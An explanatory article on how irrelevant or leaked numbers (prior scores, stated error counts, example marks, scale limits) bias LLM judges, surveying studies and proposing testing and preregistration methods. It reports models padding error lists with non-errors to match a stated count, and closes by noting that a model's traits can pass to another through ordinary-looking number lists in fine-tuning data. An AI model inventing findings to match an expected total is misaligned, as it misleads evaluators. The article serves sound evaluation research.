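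Testing a second, very different anchor can separate anchoring from a model's habitual answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a town's recycling rate and habitually answers 70%. A tester adds a slot machine that stops on 72 to the prompt, gets the answer 70%, and concludes that the model has nearly copied the anchor. But the model still answers 70% when the anchor is 22, so the anchoring index is zero and the apparent effect came from habit.

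If the anchor also pulls the answer, the result is a weighted average of the habit and the anchor. With a weight of 0.1 on the anchor, the answer is 70.2 after the high anchor and 65.2 after the low one. The index is then 5/50, or 0.1, and it would be the same for any habit. But the high anchor moves the answer only 0.2 points from its usual value of 70, while the low anchor moves it 4.8. As with the Gandhi question, those separate shifts can't show whether low numbers pull harder. The slot-machine sentence might also make the model fall back on its habit regardless of the number in the sentence, and a matched control would reveal this.

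Round anchors cause a similar problem for tests of copying, because a model that usually answers in multiples of five will often match an anchor of 70 by chance. Jhang found that answers matched a percentage in the prompt much less often on smaller response scales, although their errors grew. The models may have copied less, or the smaller scales may just have made the matching value harder to give.

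## Numbers that distort automated evaluation

Developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or labels outputs, usually from other models. Grading prompts also contain numbers, such as the score of an earlier draft, the marks on worked examples and the limits of the scale. Unlike a slot-machine number, these are often in the same units as the judge's answer, and the judge may have good reason to use them. In one 2026 experiment, a low previous score led most judges to grade identical texts lower. In another, a stated number of errors largely determined how many errors four of six models reported.

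### A previous score in the prompt

Some systems have one model write a draft and a second model score it, then send the draft back for revision until the score is high enough. If the software leaves the old score in the prompt, the second model sees it when grading the next version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an old score affects the new one, using 20 texts that stayed the same throughout.

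GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, which were meant to be competent but not exceptional. There were five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and factual answers. Eight models graded them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- The prompt added a notice that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random "prior score" between 0 and 3.99.

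The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
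| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than chance would explain in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though the drop in Llama-3.3-70B is too small to matter for most purposes. Chance could explain the changes in these two models' pass rates. The pass rate also depends on how many scores lie near 4. Gemma's average score fell less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its pass rate fell almost twice as much.

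The effect varied between texts. It averaged only −0.05 for code reviews, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other three kinds of text. Claude's interval is wide because of this variation, and more calls would not narrow it much, because there are only 20 texts.

### The score or the rest of the metadata

The design did not isolate the effect of the prior score. The third condition also added an attempt number and changed the metadata layout, and no condition replaced the score with an irrelevant number. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so we can't tell whether a high one would have raised the grades. The prompts didn't say that the score was random, so it looked like an earlier judge's failing grade for an earlier draft.

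Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's grades for one piece of creative writing, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average grade was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability that the grade began with a 4 rose from about 7% to almost 100% and was practically the same for all four prior scores. They call this a threshold-like response, because adding the metadata changed the grade but changing the prior score made little difference. With anchoring, a prior score of 1.0 should pull the grade lower than 3.9 does. A threshold makes more sense if the judge treats any failing score as a sign that something is wrong with the text.

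But the first digit can't distinguish a grade of 4.1 from one of 4.8, and another of their tests, with GPT-4.1 and a summary, looks much more like anchoring. There, each extra point in the prior score raised the grade by about 0.27. The average grade was 4.25 with no metadata and 3.82 across the same four prior scores, whose own average is 2.475. If the judge gave the prior score a weight of 0.27 and its own assessment the remaining 0.73, the expected grade would be

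0.73 × 4.25 + 0.27 × 2.475 = 3.77,

which is close to the observed 3.82. So a weighted average can account for the whole drop on this text. The same judge may respond to the presence of a failing score in one case and to its size in another, and two texts can't show which is more common. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the threshold pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed no clear response.

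### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labeled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labeled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly, and GPT-4.1 then judged them again.

Without metadata, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors. It corrected 51 when the prompt said only that this was a revision, but 25 when the full metadata included the classifier's wrong label, 48% fewer than without metadata. For the other 219 messages, the researchers put a wrong label in the metadata. GPT-4.1 had labeled 167 of these correctly without metadata, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%).

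This shows that a judge can depend on an earlier verdict whether or not the verdict is a number. These labels are categories, so the earlier verdict doesn't shift the judgment along a numerical scale.

GPT-4.1 may not have been wrong to give the label some weight. Without metadata it was right about 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the old classifier. A judge that is no better than the classifier could well become more accurate by taking the classifier's label into account. The experiment can't test this, because every label GPT-4.1 was shown was wrong, whereas the classifier's real labels were right about half the time. But a second check is meant to catch the first system's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 caught about half as many when it could see the labels.

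### A stated number of errors

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of telling models how many errors a text contains when asking them to count the errors. The test, ErrorBench, uses 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors according to a human annotator. Six models had to list the errors and give a total. One prompt asked whether the text had errors, another said that it did, and three said that it contained "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

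The table shows how far each model's total was from the true count when the prompt gave no number, and how much the total rose when the stated number went from two below the true count to two above it. The last column gives the anchoring index, calculated with averages instead of medians.

| Model | Average error with no number stated | Rise in reported total | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
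| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. GPT-5.4 therefore reported fewer errors than usual, because it lists about seven errors too many when the prompt gives no number.

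The error count stated in the prompt hardly affected the two Gemini models' answers, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said, so this does not show that they detect errors more reliably. The effect may also depend on the format. When Yang repeated the test on 83 passages, asking for a corrected text as well and allowing longer answers, stating the true count raised Gemini 3.1's score for count agreement from 0.68 to 0.91.

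### One passage through the count formula

That score is *count-F1*. It treats errors as interchangeable and compares only the totals:

- true positives = the smaller of the reported and true counts
- false positives = any excess of the reported count over the true count
- false negatives = any excess of the true count over the reported count

The usual F1 formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), then simplifies to

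count-F1 = 2 × (smaller count) / (reported count + true count).

One of the passages has four errors: "problem" for "problems", "theirselves" for "themselves", "lowly" for "badly", and a missing "this". When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves", so its count-F1 was 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4.

When the prompt gave the number of errors as six, GPT-4o reported six. One was "theirselves" again, four were about spaces before punctuation marks, and one was about an article. None of the last five matches an error that the annotator had marked, yet count-F1 rose to 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8.

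The false hint doubled count-F1, but it halved an F1 score that checks which errors the model found, from 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 0 + 3) = 0.4 for the first answer to 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 5 + 3) = 0.2 for the second. If the prompt had given the true number and GPT-4o had listed any four complaints, correct or not, count-F1 would have been a perfect 1.

The 83-passage version measured both kinds of quality. A program extracted the changes from each corrected text and compared them with those of two human annotators. The resulting edit score, F0.5, puts more weight on avoiding false corrections than on finding every error. Across the six models, stating the true count raised count-F1 by 0.22 on average and the edit score by only 0.04. The Gemini models often left out the corrected text, which affects their edit scores, but the average gains are similar without these models, at 0.25 and 0.04.

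The two measures can move in opposite directions across a whole set of passages. In the main test, Yang also scored the edits the models listed. Compared with giving no count, stating a count two below the true number raised this score in all six models but lowered count-F1 in five. A low stated count probably leads a model to list only the clearest errors, which makes its list more accurate but its total worse.

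### Anchoring, obedience or trust

Yang leaves open whether the models were anchored, followed an instruction or imitated the prompt. Ordinary anchoring doesn't fit the GPT and Claude results well, because these models usually gave exactly the stated total instead of moving part of the way towards it.

Obedience is a better explanation. The prompt gave the number of errors, and the model was instructed to "find and list all of them", so a shorter list would look unfinished. The instructions also required a fixed format with no other text, so a model that found one error when the given number was six had no permitted way to report that it could not find the rest.

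Trust in the stated count may also explain part of the effect. Someone who gives an exact count may have a marked copy of the text. The count also indicates how strict the marker was, which helps a model like GPT-5.4 that would otherwise list every questionable comma. A model that trusts the count has reason to look harder for the missing errors, but not to report errors that aren't there.

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) explicitly told models to trust a supplied score. The score had some influence, but the models rarely just copied it. Two Llama models and a Falcon model graded 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. The prompt included a score attributed to a specialized model, with instructions to treat it as a prior and adjust it only if the paper contained substantial evidence against it. The final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation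 between them was 0.32. Each paper was presented with each of the four possible scores in turn, so a reviewer that ignored them and always gave the paper the same grade would have matched 25% of the time.

In a separate comparison, the supplied score was the human reviewers' own, rounded to a whole number. Agreement with the human score rose in every setting, for example from 64% to 84% for the largest Llama. The written reviews improved less. When the supplied score corrected an overly generous grade, the reviews scored 0.24 out of 1 for covering the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found, compared with 0.20 when the grade stayed too high. As in ErrorBench, a model given the expected number can produce it without finding the reasons for it.

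### Why even reasonable trust spoils the score

A second score is useful because it is a separate measurement. If two judges grade the same text and their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points.

Now let the second judge see the first score and give it half the weight. Its own score improves, and its error falls from 1 to 0.71. But the first judge's error now counts in both scores, so the error of the overall average is

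√(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.79,

which is worse than before. The gap between the two scores is also half as large as it would have been, so the judges seem to agree much better than they do. The second judge has used the evidence sensibly, but someone who relies on the two scores as independent checks will be overconfident.

In a revision loop, the old score describes an earlier draft. If the writer has fixed the problems, a judge that still gives weight to the failing score may reject a good draft and send it back for unnecessary revision. This would also bias a comparison of two writing models. The model that fails more often at first would have more failing scores in the prompts used to judge its later drafts, and the judge would mark it down again for the same failures.

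ErrorBench is a more extreme case because the number stated in the prompt is also the correct answer used for scoring. A high count-F1 then mainly shows that the model's output matches the prompt, whether through anchoring, instruction-following or reliance on the number as accurate information. The MEDIQA-CORR 2024 task, which Yang cites, had a milder version of this problem. Each clinical note contained at most one medical error, and the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline included this fact.

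### Scores on worked examples

Grading prompts often include scored worked examples. These examples affect judges, but the studies so far changed the examples' text or selection along with their scores, so they don't isolate the effect of the scores.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a Llama-3.1-8B judge four examples of accepting or rejecting answers about videos, and varied how many were acceptances. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers in one benchmark and 63.5% in the other. The judge's acceptance rates were within 2.5 percentage points of these figures when one or two of the examples were acceptances, but rose to 86% and 83% when three were.

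Three rejections had no comparable effect in the other direction, perhaps because the judge already leans towards acceptance. But only one set of examples had three acceptances, and its mix of questions also differed. The verdicts were "Yes" and "No", so the result is only indirect evidence about numerical scores.

Examples with numerical marks can shift how generously a model grades. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite marked computer-science exams an average of 1.78 points too low out of 35. With two marked examples per question, it marked them an average of 1.09 points too high. Its typical error fell only slightly, from 3.34 points to 3.03. The examples also contained students' answers and reasons for the marks, and any of the three could have made the model more generous.

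*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a larger improvement when a group of models received marked example essays. Their average error fell from 13.42 to 3.16, well below the average difference of 6.84 between human markers, but their ranking of the essays had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human ranking. A grader could get a similar result by learning the usual mark and giving every essay something close to it, so the improvement may mean less than it seems to. The human markers also barely agreed with one another on the ranking, so the models had little consensus to match.

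The order of examples may also matter. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' grades shifted towards the most recent examples. When the examples ran from best to worst, the grades were too low.

Li, Dou and colleagues began the study *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) after a single example of a 4-point answer changed a judge's scores for unrelated answers. They gave judges a reference answer and the score it deserved. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the answers they were grading a similar score. But the researchers had a model write a different reference answer for each score, so the judges may have responded to the quality of the text as well as the number.

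A cleaner experiment would keep the examples identical and add one point to each of their scores. Even then, a good judge should probably adjust its own scores, since the example scores show how generous the grading is meant to be. They do harm mainly when the examples misrepresent that standard.

### The numbers on the scale

Changing the limits of a scale can change how well a model's scores agree with human rankings, even when each step keeps its meaning. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small Llama and Qwen models grade the coherence of news summaries on four five-point scales (0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7). For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with human rankings was 0.43 on the 3–7 scale but 0.26 on the 2–6 scale. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation was highest on the 1–5 scale (0.47) and lowest on the 2–6 scale (0.31).

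Part of the cause seems to be a preference for particular digits. The 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models favored a score of 2 on the 0–4 scale, where it is the midpoint, and also on the 2–6 scale, where it is the worst score.

Newer models are sensitive to the scale too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in length and in whether they included negative numbers or allowed decimals. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high).

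Rounding explains some of this. A model that would answer 0.3 on a decimal scale from −1 to 1 has to choose 0 or 1 if the scale allows only whole numbers, which moves its converted score by at least 0.15. Some of it also reflects a reasonable interpretation of the scale. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, especially to negative numbers, and Jo and colleagues observed that models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where it was the midpoint. Survey researchers have found that people interpret such scales in a similar way.

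A change of scale also has to be compared with the variation between two runs of the same prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this when they reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back and calculated

deficit = agreement between two runs of the normal prompt − agreement between the normal and reversed prompts.

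Reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B's grading of summaries more than gpt-5.4's. Gemma gave the same score on both scales 81% of the time and gpt-5.4 did so 82% of the time, but on the normal scale Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86%. The deficit, meaning the drop from self-agreement to agreement across scales, was therefore 0.17 for Gemma and 0.04 for gpt-5.4, whose disagreements were mostly ordinary variation.

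The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. In 25, it exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.02 and its whole confidence interval was above zero. However, reversal is an unusually hard test because the instructions contradict the common convention that higher scores are better.

Li and colleagues replaced the scores 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, and 17% of GPT-4o's scores and 33% of Qwen3-8B's changed on one benchmark. They set the temperature to 0 to make the scores repeatable, but in Kim and colleagues' study, repeated judgments by the same model differed on 2% to 36% of items at that setting. Some of the changes would probably have occurred without the new numerals, so these results also need to be compared with a baseline.

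*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges prefer scores at certain positions in the list of options, and that the order of the grading criteria also shifts the scores. Researchers who move a number within the prompt may therefore measure an effect of position.

### Sub-scores, sample values and file names

A judge that scores several qualities in a single response also has its own earlier scores in its context. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that essay sub-scores from a single call reflect a common impression, and that grading each quality in a separate call halved this effect. A 2 for grammar might lower the score the judge then gives for argument. A poor overall impression of the essay, formed before the judge wrote any score, might also lower both, and using separate calls doesn't fully distinguish these explanations.

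Prompts often show the required output format with a sample value, such as a 4 in the field where the judge will put its own score. Since a token becomes a more likely answer by appearing in the prompt, a sample score could plausibly bias the judge. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) compared output formats with and without field names and descriptions but did not vary sample values, so it doesn't show whether a sample 4 leads to more 4s than a sample 2.

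None of these grading studies varied item numbers or file names either. In the closest evidence, from tasks other than grading, irrelevant numbers shifted the answers of small models but had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the prompt described them as random. A file name such as "essay_17" is probably less of a risk than a previous score, because the number isn't on the grading scale and doesn't reflect a judgment of the text. The risk is harder to dismiss for a name such as "draft_2_of_5", which contains two possible scores and also marks the text as an early draft.

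## How to test for the effect and keep stray numbers out of evaluations

A developer can find out whether irrelevant numbers affect an evaluation by changing those numbers on purpose and keeping everything else the same. The test has seven steps:

1. List every number in the prompt as the model receives it, including dates, file names and attempt counts that software adds.
2. Sort the numbers into those the task needs, those that are informative but not needed, and those that are stray.
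3. Remove or mask whatever the task does not need.
4. Set each number that has to stay, but might distort the answers, to a low or a high value at random.
5. Compare the answers with those from a matched control.
6. Before collecting any answers, fix the smallest effect of interest and the analysis.
7. Report the results for every model and wording tried.

### Sorting and masking

The table sorts the numbers in an invented prompt for an LLM judge that grades essays.

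| Number in the prompt | Kind | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 5, pass mark of 4 | Needed | Keep it the same for every essay |
| Marks on worked examples | Needed | Keep them if they show the intended standard |
| Score of 3.2 for an earlier draft | Informative | Remove it, or test its effect |
| Sample value of 4 in the output format | Stray | Write "score" instead |
| File name "draft_2_of_5" | Stray | Rename the file |
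| Time of submission | Stray | Delete it |

The same number can belong in different rows for different tasks. A date is stray when a judge grades an essay on Hamlet but necessary when a model forecasts an election. In a grading prompt, "essay_K" is a safer mask than "essay_A", which might look like a top grade.

### Low values, high values and a control

The low and high values should lie on either side of the model's usual answer. If a judge usually gives an essay 3.5, a tester could set the earlier draft's score to 2.5 in half the prompts and 4.5 in the rest. A matched control would keep the sentence about the earlier draft but leave out the score.

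When several numbers might affect a judgment, the tester can vary each one independently. Four numbers with two values each give 16 combinations, and every answer helps measure all four effects. In the judge study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, this would have separated the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt number.

The test should also include a *positive control*, a case in which the number ought to change the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* used one alongside its new questions. For a judge, the control could be a prompt that asks it to average the earlier score with its own. If the earlier score has no effect even then, the software may be dropping it before it reaches the model, and a null result for the other prompts would not be evidence that the model ignores stray numbers.

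Randomization also helps in the evaluation itself. If the software can't drop a stray number, evaluators can draw it at random from the same distribution for every system being compared, so that it doesn't favor one of them on average.

### Writing down the plan first

Vaccaro, whose 2,430 versions of one experiment gave anchoring indices from below zero to above 1, proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI models. It asks researchers to record:

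- the exact model version, the settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the date of access;
- the full text of every prompt, including system messages and examples;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers;
- any earlier trials, including how many prompts and which models the researchers tried.

The last item guards against researchers trying fifteen prompts, preregistering the one that worked and presenting a second run as a fresh test. They can still lie about the earlier trials, but they have to do so in a public record.

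Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can easily run many versions and report the best one. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, at least for anchoring, where the choice of question or the number of answer options can change the sign of the result. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version, but it doesn't show them the versions the researchers dropped.

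The plan can cover many versions and allow for adjustments. Researchers might register three models, ten wordings and a rule for combining the results, then report all 30 combinations. They can also register conditional changes, such as replacing any question that a model answers correctly every time in a pilot. For a company's internal evaluation, a dated file that nobody edits after testing starts would provide most of the benefit of registration.

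Settings also need checking after the run. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan asked reasoning models to use at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under all three limits, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Someone who recorded only the requested limits would not have noticed that the conditions hardly differed.

### Why more questions help more than more samples

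Asking each question hundreds of times is easy, but it measures the effect precisely only on those questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from all those the developer might have asked. With k questions and n measurements of each, the standard error of the average is

standard error = √(between-question variance / k + within-question variance / (k × n)).

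Suppose the true anchoring index varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement, which takes one answer after the low number and one after the high number, varies around the question's true index with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two designs with 2,000 measurements each then give:

- 20 questions, 100 measurements each: √(0.01/20 + 0.09/2,000) = 0.023
- 80 questions, 25 measurements each: √(0.01/80 + 0.09/2,000) = 0.013

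With 20 questions, even unlimited measurements could not bring the standard error below 0.022, because the first term doesn't depend on n. But if a developer cares only about a fixed set of prompts, such as 20 templates that will run unchanged, differences between questions add no uncertainty, and more samples are enough to reduce the error.

Kraishan's test of an instruction to restate the numbers had this problem. The test included about 850 answers with that instruction but only five anchoring questions, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance.

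Questions about the same text provide less evidence than the same number of questions about different texts. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with many questions per passage, treating each passage as a group, and it was three times as large. Ten questions about each of eight essays may therefore be closer to eight independent questions than to 80.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise. At that setting, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. In a test for anchoring, a number that raised the probability of an answer from 10% to 40% might therefore have no visible effect, while one that raised it from 49% to 51% could appear to change the answer completely. If the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, the tester can eliminate sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly.

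### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

When a result is not significant, an *equivalence test* can show whether the effect is too small to matter, but researchers must first choose the smallest effect they would care about.

That size should depend on the decision the evaluation supports. If a team would switch judges over a difference of 0.1 points, a shift of 0.01 is harmless but one of 0.08 isn't. The team should also consider whether the number affects all the systems being compared, because a shift that lowers every grade equally leaves the ranking unchanged, although it can still push some answers below a pass mark.

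Suppose the team decides that an anchoring index between −0.05 and 0.05 is too small to matter. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether the data rule out an index of 0.05 or more, and one of whether they rule out −0.05 or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

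If both designs above found an average index of 0.015, neither result would be significantly different from zero, but they would support different conclusions:

- With 20 questions, the interval is −0.023 to 0.053. It extends past 0.05, so the test is inconclusive.
- With 80 questions, the interval is −0.006 to 0.036. It lies inside the limits, so the team can treat the number as harmless.

An effect can also be significant and still too small to matter, as it would be with an interval from 0.01 to 0.04.

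By the same arithmetic, a team that takes 25 measurements per question needs about 50 questions for an 80% chance of a conclusive result if the true index is zero. Taking 100 measurements per question would reduce the number of questions only to about 40.

The team has to set the limits before it sees the results, as Jhang did, because almost any null result passes if the limits are wide enough.

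### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the judge's prompt. One was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. The other was an instruction to analyze the text criterion by criterion before grading it. They used GPT-4.1 and one summary, with prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9.

| Addition to the prompt | Grade without metadata | Grade with metadata | Change | Rise in grade per extra point of prior score |
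|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the metadata still lowered the grade by about as much as before. In a test with only low and high prior scores, the warning would have looked completely successful. It raised grades with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, which could be mistaken for removing half the problem, but it raised grades without metadata slightly more. A test of a remedy therefore needs a control prompt that includes the remedy but not the number.

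Step-by-step analysis made the shift larger and used 18% more tokens. These results come from one text, so they show that the remedies can fail but don't measure how often.

The warning worked better on the messages that GPT-4.1 had to label. Without a remedy, adding a wrong label to the prompt lowered accuracy from 76% to 68% on messages that the older classifier had labeled correctly. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label, although the interval for the difference runs from −5 to +5 points. On messages that the classifier had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 30% of the errors when it couldn't see the wrong label and 23% when it could, so the label still prevented about a quarter of the corrections.

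In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun had less success countering hints attributed to an expert. On 12 questions, they told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the hint, reason step by step, state general principles first or reflect on their answers. None of the four instructions reliably reduced anchoring. For example, they asked for the temperature in Ottawa and included a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart with no added instruction and 15.6 degrees apart when it was told to ignore the prediction.

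More reasoning did not help in Kraishan's study either. As the limit on thinking tokens rose, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from using none to an average of about 600, but the overall size of its biases didn't fall. Across the models, anchoring didn't reliably decline as the amount of reasoning increased. Reasoning models were less affected than others in SynAnchors, but they were also trained differently, so we can't conclude that longer reasoning is the cause.

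### Remedies that made matters worse

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of SynAnchors questions that the anchor affected.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
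| Relevant background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Second attempt at the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a low one | 36.7% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a high one | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

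For irrelevant numbers, the share rose in 10 of the 14 combinations of remedy and model, stayed the same in two and fell only with fine-tuning. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which ignores the direction of a change. Fine-tuning may have helped slightly, but the reduction amounts to only a few questions, each worth about 2.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning also did not help with comparison questions.

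For comparison questions, asking the model to set a standard for the answer and then reason from it worked best. This halved the share in Llama, but it raised the share for irrelevant numbers in both models. A developer who tested this method on one kind of anchor and used it against the other could make an evaluation worse.

### Hints from several sides and multiple estimates

Lou and Sun recommend giving a model hints from several angles, so that no single one dominates. They put both experts' predictions in the prompt. On eight of the 12 questions, one prediction was higher and the other lower than the answer GPT-4 had given without them, and its new answer was very close to its original one. On the Ottawa question, its answer went from 68°F to 68.5°F.

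On the other four questions, the answers stayed far from the original. In one case GPT-4 answered 234,700 with no prediction, and 522,600 or 381,525 when it reasoned step by step with one of the two predictions. With both, it answered 453,543, very close to the average of those two answers, so it seems to have compromised between the predictions. A compromise restores the original answer only if the two predictions happen to shift it equally in opposite directions. A developer would have to know the original answer to choose such a pair, and leaving both predictions out is a simpler way to get it. The advice makes more sense for informative numbers, where several independent sources are usually better than one.

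Jhang tested a different output format, in which the model gives five estimates with weights and software calculates their weighted average. For random numbers, the average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. Jhang did not formally test either change, so these results don't establish that the format helps or harms.

The format can also affect other judgments. Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. With five estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b's average error rose by about 11 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by about four. A developer who adopts the format to reduce anchoring should therefore check the whole evaluation's accuracy.

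### Why removal is safer than an instruction to ignore

A model told to ignore a number has to give the answer it would have given without it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) reports that models are bad at this when the information they should ignore concerns a user's beliefs. The models could make truly blind decisions when they could send the question to a copy of themselves that had not seen the information.

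A model can also correct too much. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated how likely an outcome was from a short description of a situation. One version of the prompt revealed that the outcome had occurred and included an instruction to ignore that. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have given the same probability with both versions. gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities when the prompt revealed the outcome. Overcorrection would produce this pattern, but Jhang doesn't identify the cause, and the wording of the question may have contributed.

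Removing the number avoids both problems and is easier to verify. A text search can confirm that a number is gone, whereas checking that an instruction works takes a new experiment for each model and task. Kapetanovic and colleagues also consider leaving out irrelevant metadata the direct safeguard, and they found no instruction they could recommend in general.

Even if an earlier score is useful, the judge doesn't need to see it. Software can get a blind score from the judge and then combine the two scores with a fixed weight. The developer then knows how much the earlier score counts and can change the weight without another round of prompt testing.

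### When a number should stay

Some numbers should stay in the prompt because they define the task. A judge model needs the limits of the scale, and a model that checks a budget needs the figures in it. Deleting a reference figure would also make the answers worse if the figure is more recent than the model's training data. Numbers that will be present in real use should stay too. Testing a negotiating assistant without the seller's opening price would reveal little about how it handles real sellers.

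Yang recommends leaving the expected error count out of the prompt unless the purpose is to measure how strongly it affects the model. Yang also advises developers to monitor how often a system's output exactly matches a count supplied by a user, a template or another program. A high match rate doesn't prove copying, since the supplied count may be right, but occasionally supplying a wrong count would show whether the system copies it.

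When a number stays in the prompt, the main score should measure something the number doesn't reveal. A proofreading model, for example, should be scored mainly on which errors it found, with the total number of errors as a secondary measure.

### Checking fine-tuning data from another model

Searching training data for suspicious numbers is not enough, because a model's preference can pass to another model through number lists that look ordinary. The developer should also record which model generated the data and under what system prompt. Traits pass much more easily between models with the same starting weights, so it is usually safer to use data from a model in a different family than the one being trained.

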